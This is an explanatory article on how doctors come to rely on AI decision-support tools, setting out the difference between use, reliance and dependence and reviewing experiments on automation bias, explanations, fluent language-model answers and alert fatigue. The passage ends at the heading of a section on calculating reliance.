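# How doctors come to rely on AI decision support, and how that reliance is measured over time

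## What does it mean for a doctor to rely on an AI tool?

AI decision support is software that gives clinicians a finding, risk score, diagnosis or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from the 1950s and 1960s to the expert systems of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which applied rules to imitate a specialist's diagnostic reasoning. Most newer tools learn patterns from large collections of scans, patient records or text. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026).

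Reliance is the degree to which a clinician's decision follows the tool's output. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A doctor may follow an alert she distrusts because she is tired, or never open software she admires. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer of the software's output. This depends on doctors reviewing well and consistently, which AHRQ warns they do not always do. It also makes reliance hard to interpret from outside, because a doctor who agrees with a tool more each year may have learned when it is right or may have stopped checking it.

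### What the doctor sees

During a colonoscopy, the doctor steers a camera through the bowel while software draws a box on the live video around any spot that resembles a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. The box may vanish as the camera moves, so the doctor has to judge quickly whether to stop, but she can look directly at the tissue inside it.

Some radiology software reorders the queue of scans waiting to be read. It analyses each new scan before a radiologist opens it and moves the scan up the list if it detects, for example, signs of bleeding in the brain. Often the radiologist sees only a flag beside the patient's name and nothing on the image. The flag changes when she reads the scan, and perhaps what she expects to find. It can affect patients even if she reads every image perfectly, because scans without a flag wait longer.

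Risk alert software uses measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results to score the chance that a patient will deteriorate or has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the score passes a threshold, a warning appears in the patient record. Such a forecast is hard to check at the bedside because the patient may still look well. In one hospital study that Handler describes, a model trained on vital signs from wearable sensors predicted deterioration 8 to 24 hours before the standard alerts.

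A language model is software that writes text in reply to a typed question. Products now available to doctors include OpenEvidence, ChatGPT for Clinicians and a chatbot version of the reference work UpToDate, the Miami Herald reported. With these tools, the doctor chooses when to ask and what to mention. The answer may contain a dozen separate claims, so she can take the drug dose from it and ignore the diagnosis. Rahdari and colleagues observed 12 clinicians working through complex written cases. The clinicians mostly used the model to look things up. They scanned its answer, picked out a detail that confirmed their view and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers gave the model a specific role, such as that of a specialist. The study is too small to show how common either habit is, but it illustrates that a doctor may rely on only part of a written answer.

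### How many physicians use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* gives the most detailed breakdown for the United States ("augmented intelligence" is the association's term for AI). The association surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026, and 1,342 of them answered the question about which AI applications they currently use in their practice. Of these, 72% named at least one application from a list of 17, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Another 9% were unsure which AI applications their practice offered, and 19% reported none.

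A higher figure, 81%, circulates more widely. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, a press release about the survey, gives it as the share of physicians who use AI. In the breakdown, the 81% is labeled "any awareness or use" and combines the 72% who named an application with the 9% who were unsure, so 72% is the better figure for use alone.

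The association published shares for seven applications:

| Application | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
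| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of this use is not diagnostic, since only about a quarter of the physicians who named any application (17 of every 72) named assistive diagnosis. The answers are self-reports, and a physician may not think to mention software that reorders a queue in the background. The association also lengthened its list from 15 applications to 17 and began counting partly completed questionnaires, so the growth since 2024 is approximate.

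Other surveys give different totals, partly because their questions differ. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 89% of the 1,007 clinicians surveyed by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America had used AI for work in the past year. Among primary care doctors, 76% had used it to gather information about symptoms and conditions, and 53% to review test results or imaging. The 53% is far above the 17% for assistive diagnosis. Reviewing a result is different from making a diagnosis, and having used a tool is a lower bar than building it into one's practice. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that primary care doctors don't use AI in diagnostic work. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that use among members of Doximity, an online network for physicians, rose from 47% in April 2025 to 63% in January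 2026. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports that by August more than 65% used AI daily or weekly. Members of a digital network may be readier than other physicians to take up new software.

Usage logs record what doctors do without relying on their memory. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed the use of OpenEvidence by about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries and diagnosis for 13.9%. Questions about treatment and management, which can also influence care, made up 33.1% of physicians' queries, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence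 is all the rage. But who is using it?* About 70% of surgeons' queries concerned topics outside surgery, where a surgeon is probably less able to spot a wrong answer. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, but it did not fund the work.

### Use, reliance and dependence

Surveys and logs like these measure use, meaning how often doctors consult a tool. They don't measure reliance, which is how far doctors' decisions follow the tool, or dependence. Dependence is how much worse doctors perform when a tool they are used to is absent than they did before they had it.

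Doctors can use AI without considering it key to their decisions. In a Russian poll of 650 doctors, reported in Sostav's *75% врачей в России используют ИИ в работе* ("75% of doctors in Russia use AI at work"), 59% of the doctors had revised a decision at least once after consulting AI, but only 3% called its role in their decisions key. The poll did not establish whether the revised decisions were better than the originals.

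Measuring dependence requires testing a doctor's unaided performance, or how well they do the task without the tool. A drop in unaided performance may be brief if the doctor has only lost an old routine and recovers it within days. Deskilling, by contrast, is a lasting decline in the doctor's own ability after a period of using a tool.

The invented example of Dr Lind, a hospital physician, shows how the three quantities can change in different directions. Before she has a language model to consult, she chooses the right treatment in 82 of 100 test cases. In her first year with the tool, she consults it about 60 of every 100 patients, and when its answer contradicts her plan, she adopts the answer 40% of the time. She has stopped reading the guidelines herself, and on an equally hard test without the tool she scores 74, so her dependence is 8 points. By her third year she knows which problems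 she handles well, so she consults the tool about only 30 of every 100 patients, mostly those with unfamiliar conditions. She adopts 80% of the answers that contradict her plan, but she now studies those answers afterwards, and her unaided score is back up to 81.

Her use has halved, her reliance has doubled and her dependence has almost disappeared. A hospital that counted only her log-ins would conclude that she had lost interest in the tool, and if it counted only how often she changed her mind, it might suspect that she had stopped thinking. If she instead copied the answers without studying them, her use and reliance could look the same while her unaided score fell to 66.

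### Who decides first

To tell whether a tool changed a decision, an observer needs to know what the doctor would have decided alone. Whether the observer can see that unaided decision depends on the reading order. In sequential reading, the doctor examines the case and decides first, then sees the tool's output and may revise. In concurrent reading, the doctor sees the case and the output together.

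Suppose a radiologist looks at a wrist X-ray and records "no fracture". The software then marks a thin line in the bone, and she changes her report. This is sequential reading, and because both of her decisions are recorded, the difference between them shows the tool's influence. In concurrent reading, the mark is on the image from the start. The record would then contain only "fracture", and nobody could tell whether she would have found it herself. Researchers who study concurrent reading therefore need a separate comparison, such as the same doctor reading similar cases without the tool.

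The type of tool often determines whether a doctor sees its output before, while or after she forms her own opinion. Software that draws boxes on a live colonoscopy image gives its output while she is reading the image, whereas software that flags scans in a radiologist's queue can do so before she has seen the scan at all. A doctor can consult a language model before or after forming a view. Sequential reading, in which the doctor forms an opinion before seeing the tool's output, takes more time. It also does not necessarily show how well she performs unaided, because she may take less care over her first opinion if she knows that software will check her work.

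### When reliance is right and when it is wrong

Whether following a tool is good or bad depends on whether the tool is right. Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong. For example, a dermatologist might remove a harmless mole because the software rated it a melanoma. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the tool when it is right, as when a radiologist mistakes a lung tumour the tool has marked for a blood vessel. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The radiologist would do this by accepting the tool's mark on the tumour and dismissing another on a healed rib.

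Over-reliance can lead a doctor to make errors of commission or omission. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as starting antibiotics after a false sepsis alert. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it, such as a polyp with no box around it. Omission errors are harder to count because they leave nothing in the record until someone finds what the doctor missed. Automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight at the expense of contrary evidence, can cause either error.

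An experiment from July 2026 shows that a wrong label from an AI can sway doctors' judgment. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes how Aranzazu Viñas and her colleagues asked doctors to judge a treatment for a fictitious disease. An AI had wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and others as less sensitive. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective in the patients labelled highly sensitive. Because the disease was fictitious, the doctors had no medical knowledge of it to weigh against the label, so the effect may be weaker in a specialist's own field.

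How closely a doctor should follow a tool depends on how often it is right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags, so software that flags 90 of 100 patients with lung tumours has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, so software that does not flag 95 of 100 healthy patients has a specificity of 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. If 20 of 100 sepsis alerts are for patients who have sepsis, the positive predictive value is 20%.

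When a condition is rare, most of a tool's alerts can be false even if its sensitivity and specificity are high. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 9 of the 10 patients with sepsis and 99 of the 990 without it, so only 9 of its 108 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%. A doctor who rejects eleven of every twelve alerts may be relying on this tool as she should. But her override rate, the share of the tool's outputs of a given kind that clinicians reject, would seem worryingly high to anyone who did not know how many alerts were false.

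### Why joint accuracy hides reliance

Many studies compare the accuracy of doctors who have a tool with that of doctors who do not. The comparison matters for patients, but it does not show how the doctors reached their scores. For example, two radiologists might answer a yes-or-no question about 100 scans with software that is right on 90 of them. Dr Ames accepts every output and gets 90 right. Dr Bose rejects 8 of the 10 wrong outputs but also 8 of the 90 correct ones, so she gets 82 plus 8 right, which is also 90. Dr Ames over-relied on the software ten times, while Dr Bose over-relied twice and under-relied eight times.

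The difference would show if the tool got worse, perhaps after the hospital bought a new scanner. If the tool were right on only 70 scans, Dr Ames would get 70 right. Dr Bose, rejecting wrong and right outputs at the same rates as before, would get about 88.

Real trials leave the same ambiguity. Handler reports that in Germany, radiologists who could choose whether to consult an AI system found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms. That is good for patients, but it does not by itself show how often a radiologist followed a wrong suggestion or dismissed a right one. Rahdari and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 92 practising physicians worked through treatment decisions. Those who had the language model GPT-4 alongside their usual resources scored higher than those who had only the usual resources, and GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who had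 it. The physicians with GPT-4 may have adopted most of its answers, or corrected some of its mistakes and made others of their own. They spent more time on each case than the physicians without it, which is evidence against simple copying but does not show how often they kept a correct plan when GPT-4 gave wrong advice.

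## Why do doctors accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones?

Psychologists studied over-reliance on machines in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms before AI was common in hospitals. Autopilots and warning systems had turned pilots into monitors, and some missed faults shown on another instrument in front of them. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite failures. Misuse means relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it poorly or let it distort their decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would help, which they linked to frequent false alarms.

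Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that people monitored automation worst when other tasks competed for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented it. *Automation bias* (2012), a systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, extended this research to medicine. In some of the studies it covered, clinicians made a correct decision on their own, then changed it to follow wrong advice from decision support software.

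Researchers have since run similar experiments with AI, or with software that doctors believed to be AI. The results suggest several reasons why doctors follow wrong advice, and more than one can affect the same doctor at once.

### A tool that is right at first

A doctor who has seen a tool give ten right answers in a row has some reason to expect the eleventh to be right, and may check it less carefully. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) set up this situation for 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a grade to show with each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

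| Radiologists | Number | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 images with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist gave only two or three correct grades on average, and a very experienced one gave five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The groups hardly differed when the suggestion was right, so experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a wrong suggestion that raised the grade, which could mean needless tests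 for a healthy woman. Radiologists also read faster as the session went on, perhaps because they were checking less or getting used to the screen.

The experiment did not isolate whether early reliability made the radiologists defer to the tool, though it is often cited as evidence of this, because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first. To measure the effect of those suggestions, the researchers would have needed a second group whose tool made mistakes from the start. The tool was also simulated, and its 30% error rate after the first ten suggestions was unusually high. Comparing responses to right and wrong suggestions also doesn't show how many errors the radiologists would have made without the tool.

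Other experiments did include that unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below its unaided level. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who each examined 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks were false and pointed to harmless features that resemble an aneurysm, such as a slight widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very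 experienced readers it stayed at 19.

The most experienced readers of brain scans were therefore not misled by the kind of error that misled the most experienced readers of mammograms. Chance could explain part of the difference, because each group was so small. The tasks also differ. A specialist who has seen many harmless widenings can recognise another one on a brain scan, but a mammogram doesn't visibly show which of two neighbouring grades of suspicion is correct.

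A smaller experiment by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, also suggests that experience matters. The researchers gave 21 clinicians written cases of children who might have autism, half of them with suggestions from software. Trainees judged none of the cases correctly when the software was wrong and 69% when it was right. Fully trained clinicians judged 67% correctly when it was wrong and 56% when it was right. Bad advice shouldn't improve a doctor's judgment, so the result for trained clinicians is a sign of how little data there was. The clinicians made only 42 decisions with the software, and its advice was wrong in about a quarter of them.

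### Checking takes effort

A doctor can protect herself from a wrong suggestion only if she checks it, and some suggestions are much harder to check than others. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed research on this difficulty, which they called verification complexity. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, the harder an output is to confirm independently, the more likely users are to defer to it. A doctor can confirm a box around a polyp at a glance, but to confirm a sepsis forecast she would have to review the laboratory results, examine the patient and perhaps wait several hours.

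Simple arithmetic shows why a busy doctor might stop checking. If each check takes *t* minutes, the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a check catches a share *c* of those errors, then the time she spends for each error she catches is

*t* / (*e* × *c*).

Suppose a doctor takes 3 minutes to check each of a tool's suggestions and catches half of its errors. If the tool is wrong in 24% of cases, as it was across all 50 images in the mammogram experiment, she spends 25 minutes checking for each error she catches. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, she spends 300 minutes. Her checks find errors less often as the tool improves, although each error may harm a patient just as badly. A doctor with a full waiting room will find it harder to spare those 300 minutes than one taking part in an experiment, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that competing tasks make people worse monitors.

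Eye-tracking offers some direct evidence that doctors look less when software finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which the AI wrongly indicated no cancer on some mammograms that showed it. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time. At least some of these omission errors therefore seem to have begun with where the readers looked, before they had a finding of their own to compare with the software's.

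Doctors can put in less effort without care getting worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and reduced reading work by 44%. If radiologists had been missing more cancers, more would have come to light between screening rounds, but such cancers were no more common than with ordinary screening. Patients were no worse off on these measures despite the reduced checking, presumably because the software was accurate and the programme directed radiologists' attention to the scans that needed it.

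### Explanations can persuade without informing

Developers often add explanations so that doctors can tell good suggestions from bad ones. This works only if the explanation for a wrong answer looks worse than the explanation for a right one. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment that tested two kinds of explanation. A local explanation marks the part of the image that mattered most, for instance with a box around an area of pneumonia. A global explanation shows similar images from earlier patients. In the experiment, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI.

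When the advice was correct, the physicians' accuracy averaged 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, it averaged 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Most physicians missed the errors with either kind of explanation. Local explanations also led them to accept or reject the advice sooner, whether it was right or wrong, so agreeing quickly did not mean they had recognised good advice.

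Compared with similar images, the boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 when it was wrong. Physicians would therefore do better with boxes for any tool that is right more than a quarter of the time. This assumes the differences hold outside eight simulated cases. A hospital might also give rare errors more weight than they carry in the average, particularly if the tool fails on one kind of patient.

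Some written explanations help doctors notice a mistake better than others. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. The other two forms led to no statistically clear improvement.

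The researchers also counted how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong. With the step-by-step account, they matched in 30.4% of cases, close to the 25.0% to 30.6% with a bare diagnosis. With the list of five diagnoses, radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis listed first in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. The higher agreement with the list is surprising, because doctors learn to draw up such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early.

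A step-by-step account may help because the doctor can compare each step with the scan. If the text describes a mass in the left kidney and she sees none, she has a reason to reject the conclusion. But GPT-4's accuracy also differed between formats, which makes their effects harder to compare. It was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and on 65% when only the first item of its list counted. That left about four wrong cases with the step-by-step format and seven with the list, and the wrong answers may not have been equally convincing. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they no longer found a significant benefit from the step-by-step account.

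Explanations have similarly mixed effects across the wider literature. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of these, researchers reported that explanations made the AI's output easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. In 22, the format mattered, and some formats added mental work or made users more certain than the output warranted. The two groups overlap because the same experiment can show that one explanation helps and another misleads.

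### Fluent language

Language models write wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. Doctors who judge a colleague's opinion partly by the quality of the argument may judge a chatbot's answer the same way, and a list of citations may reassure them further.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 to test doctors' vulnerability to flawed AI recommendations. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Consulting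 the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These figures cover all six cases. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on the three cases where its advice was sound, the gap on the other three was about twice as large as the averages suggest.

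Some of that gap may have arisen because the flawed group lacked correct advice, rather than because wrong advice misled it. On the three altered cases, one group had a correct answer available and the other had a wrong one, and no group worked without ChatGPT. The trial also provides little evidence about fluency, because both groups received fluent text. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong diagnosis in polished prose and in terse or clumsy prose. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to the model's errors when they could choose whether to consult it. The same team has since tried a behavioural nudge as a remedy (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

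A larger experiment from August 2026 suggests that experience protects doctors from a persuasive explanation, at least in some conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes how Orson Xu and colleagues gave an AI tool for judging skin conditions to nearly 800 people, ranging from members of the public to primary care physicians. Among the public, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. Xu's interpretation is that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas a less experienced person treats the explanation as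 part of the evidence.

That protection was weaker when physicians saw the AI's answer before forming their own. They deferred to it more, especially when it came with a written explanation. This may help explain why Xu's results differ from those from Pakistan, where physicians could open ChatGPT's recommendation before they had a diagnosis in mind. The tasks also differed, since a doctor judging a rash can see it, while a doctor reading a written case has only the facts its author included.

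There is less evidence from real consultations, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists had help from a chatbot, PreA, before seeing their patients. If these specialists had copied the model's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of specialists without it. The researchers trained software to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it performed little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. These results are good evidence against wholesale copying, but such comparisons could miss a few doctors who followed a few wrong suggestions, because notes can look alike on average even when individual decisions change.

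### Labels that outlast the evidence

In the July 2026 experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from the result when a tool misleads them. They showed physicians 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease, one at a time. An AI labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. At the end, each physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

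The labels meant nothing. The researchers defined the drug's true effect as the difference between two recovery rates:

effect = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label, so the correct rating was 50 for both types. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

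| | First experiment: high sensitivity | First experiment: low sensitivity | Second experiment: high sensitivity | Second experiment: low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians were almost exactly right about the patients with the low-sensitivity label and too optimistic about the others. They still withheld a useful drug from nearly half of the patients with that label, which could have harmed those patients. In the second experiment, physicians believed that an ineffective drug worked for everyone and that it worked better in patients for whom the AI had predicted it would.

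The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the error. In the second experiment, an average physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 patients with the high-sensitivity label, and about 16 of those recovered. She gave it to only 11 of the 30 with the low-sensitivity label, and about 8 recovered. If she remembered how many patients took the drug and got better, she had seen twice as many successes in the first group, which matched the labels. To find the error, she needed to compare treated patients with untreated ones. But she had left only six or seven patients with the high-sensitivity label untreated, and four or five of them recovered anyway. Vinas and colleagues found correlations that fit this explanation but don't prove it. Physicians who gave more doses to patients of a given type tended to rate the drug as more effective for that type, except for patients with the high-sensitivity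 label in the first experiment, for whom there was no significant link.

The same loop could stop doctors learning from experience in a clinic. A dermatologist who removes only the moles that software flags will get laboratory results only for those moles. She will find out about some false alarms, but a melanoma that the software missed may not be found for months, and then perhaps by another doctor. After ten years she could be more confident in the tool while having little new evidence about how often it misses melanomas. The doctors given invented patients at least got prompt and complete results, which doctors treating real patients often don't.

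The participants may have had good reasons to follow the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that deferring to one may be sensible when a disease is entirely unfamiliar. Nobody had told the participants whether the AI had passed any tests, and many may have assumed that it had. These reasons explain the treatment choices better than they explain the final ratings, because a doctor may sensibly follow a protocol and still notice that patients without the drug recover just as often.

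The effect may not depend on AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet volunteers whose patients carried similar labels that were not presented as an AI's work. Neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability made a measurable difference to how often they gave the drug. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' trust in a tool would therefore have learned little about which of them were following the tool's labels.

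### Doctors who give the tool too little weight

Doctors given an accurate tool often remain less accurate than the tool, which suggests that they don't simply defer to it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 or with conventional resources alone. Sánchez reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could have got better answers from the model but often didn't use them, although the model working alone may have received fuller or better-worded questions than they typed. By contrast, GPT-4 did raise physicians' scores in the trial of treatment decisions that Rahdari and colleagues describe.

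In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that first appeared in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. They compared these estimates with what a correct calculation would have produced from the same information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own impressions. The AI predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses, but information about the patient's history did.

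An invented example shows what too little weight means. A radiologist thinks that a shadow has a 20% chance of being a tumour, which is odds of 1 to 4. The software marks it. Suppose that such a mark is 16 times as common on tumours as on harmless shadows. The correct calculation multiplies the odds by 16:

odds after the mark = odds before the mark × 16^*w*,

where *w* is the weight she gives the software. With full weight, *w* = 1, the odds become 16 to 4 and the probability rises to 80%. With half weight, *w* = ½, she multiplies the odds by only 4 and arrives at 50%. With no weight, she stays at 20%.

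Agarwal and colleagues found a second mistake, which can lead a doctor to give the AI too much weight instead of too little. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves, but a radiologist and a program often react to the same feature of an image. If the edge of the shadow had already made the radiologist suspicious and the software reacted to the same edge, she has already counted part of the software's evidence. The correct multiplier might then be 4 rather than 16, and she would be far too confident if she gave the mark full weight.

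Under-reliance can also develop through repetition. When clinicians receive too many alerts, especially false ones, they respond to them less, which is called alert fatigue. It combines two processes that are hard to separate. A doctor may learn, correctly, that most alerts from a certain system are false. She may also become habituated, reacting less to any repeated signal regardless of its content. Strong and colleagues found that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' reviewing work and disrupted their tasks, which gives them a practical reason to start dismissing alerts quickly.

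The difference matters for patients even when the override rate does not change. The tool in the earlier sepsis example gives 108 alerts, of which 9 are correct. Dr Okafor looks at each alert and rejects 95 of the 99 false ones and 1 of the 9 correct ones. Dr Lund, who is tired of the alerts, dismisses 96 without looking, and by chance 88 of these are false and 8 are correct. Both doctors override 96 of the 108 alerts, or 89%, but Dr Okafor responds to eight patients with sepsis and Dr Lund responds to one.

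Some tools deserve little weight. Sánchez cites independent tests of a sepsis model that hospitals were already using, which found an area under the curve of 0.63. This means that if one patient with sepsis and one without were chosen at random, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A doctor who often disregarded such a model would have good reason, even though she could look stubborn on a dashboard.

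### How the same doctor can do both

The same behaviour can count as over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on how researchers measure it. The radiologist in the example above raises her estimate of the chance of a tumour from 20% to 50% after the software marks a scan, when the correct answer is 80%. Suppose she orders a biopsy, the removal of a tissue sample, whenever her estimate reaches 50%. Among 100 patients in this position, 80 have a tumour and 20 do not, and she orders a biopsy for all of them. Researchers who examine only the 20 patients whom the software marked wrongly will see her follow bad advice every time, while those who compare her estimates with the correct probability will find that she gave the software too little weight.

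Studies like Dratsch's count doctors' errors on cases where the researchers know the advice is wrong, while Agarwal's compares a doctor's estimates with the best use of all the available evidence. Even a doctor with perfect judgment would show some over-reliance by the first measure, because if she cannot tell a tool's rare errors from its correct answers, using it sensibly means following some of those errors. It is more worrying when she follows advice she could have seen was wrong, such as a false mark on a scan she would have read correctly alone.

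Doctors do behave differently in different tasks, so the definitions don't account for everything. Much depends on what doctors know apart from the tool's output. The physicians in the drug experiments knew nothing else about the disease, so the label gave them information they lacked. The very experienced readers of brain scans could compare each mark with anatomy they knew well, and the false marks didn't change how often they called a scan unremarkable. When doctors have a strong impression of their own, the greater risk may be that they dismiss advice that conflicts with it. This may be one reason the physicians in Goh's study gained so little from GPT-4.

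The form and timing of the output probably matter as well. A doctor can accept a single BI-RADS grade with a click, but she has to combine a probability of 63% with her own view, and she may find it easier to make a small adjustment and move on. If she sees the answer before forming an opinion, it can become her starting point, as Xu's experiment suggests. An alert that interrupts her while she is treating another patient comes when she has little time to consider it.

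Incentives can encourage doctors to accept wrong suggestions or reject right ones. If a radiologist ignores the AI's mark on a lung and it later proves to have been cancer, there is a record of her mistake. If she follows a false mark, the burden falls mostly on the patient, who has an extra scan. She therefore has a reason to follow even doubtful marks. A ward doctor who answers a sepsis alert has less time for other patients, and most alerts turn out to be false, so she has a reason to dismiss the next one. In most of these experiments the patients were invented or their outcomes already settled, and the physicians risked neither a lawsuit nor a longer shift. The results are therefore better evidence of what can mislead a doctor than of how often it happens in ordinary practice.

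## How is reliance calculated from a doctor's decisions?

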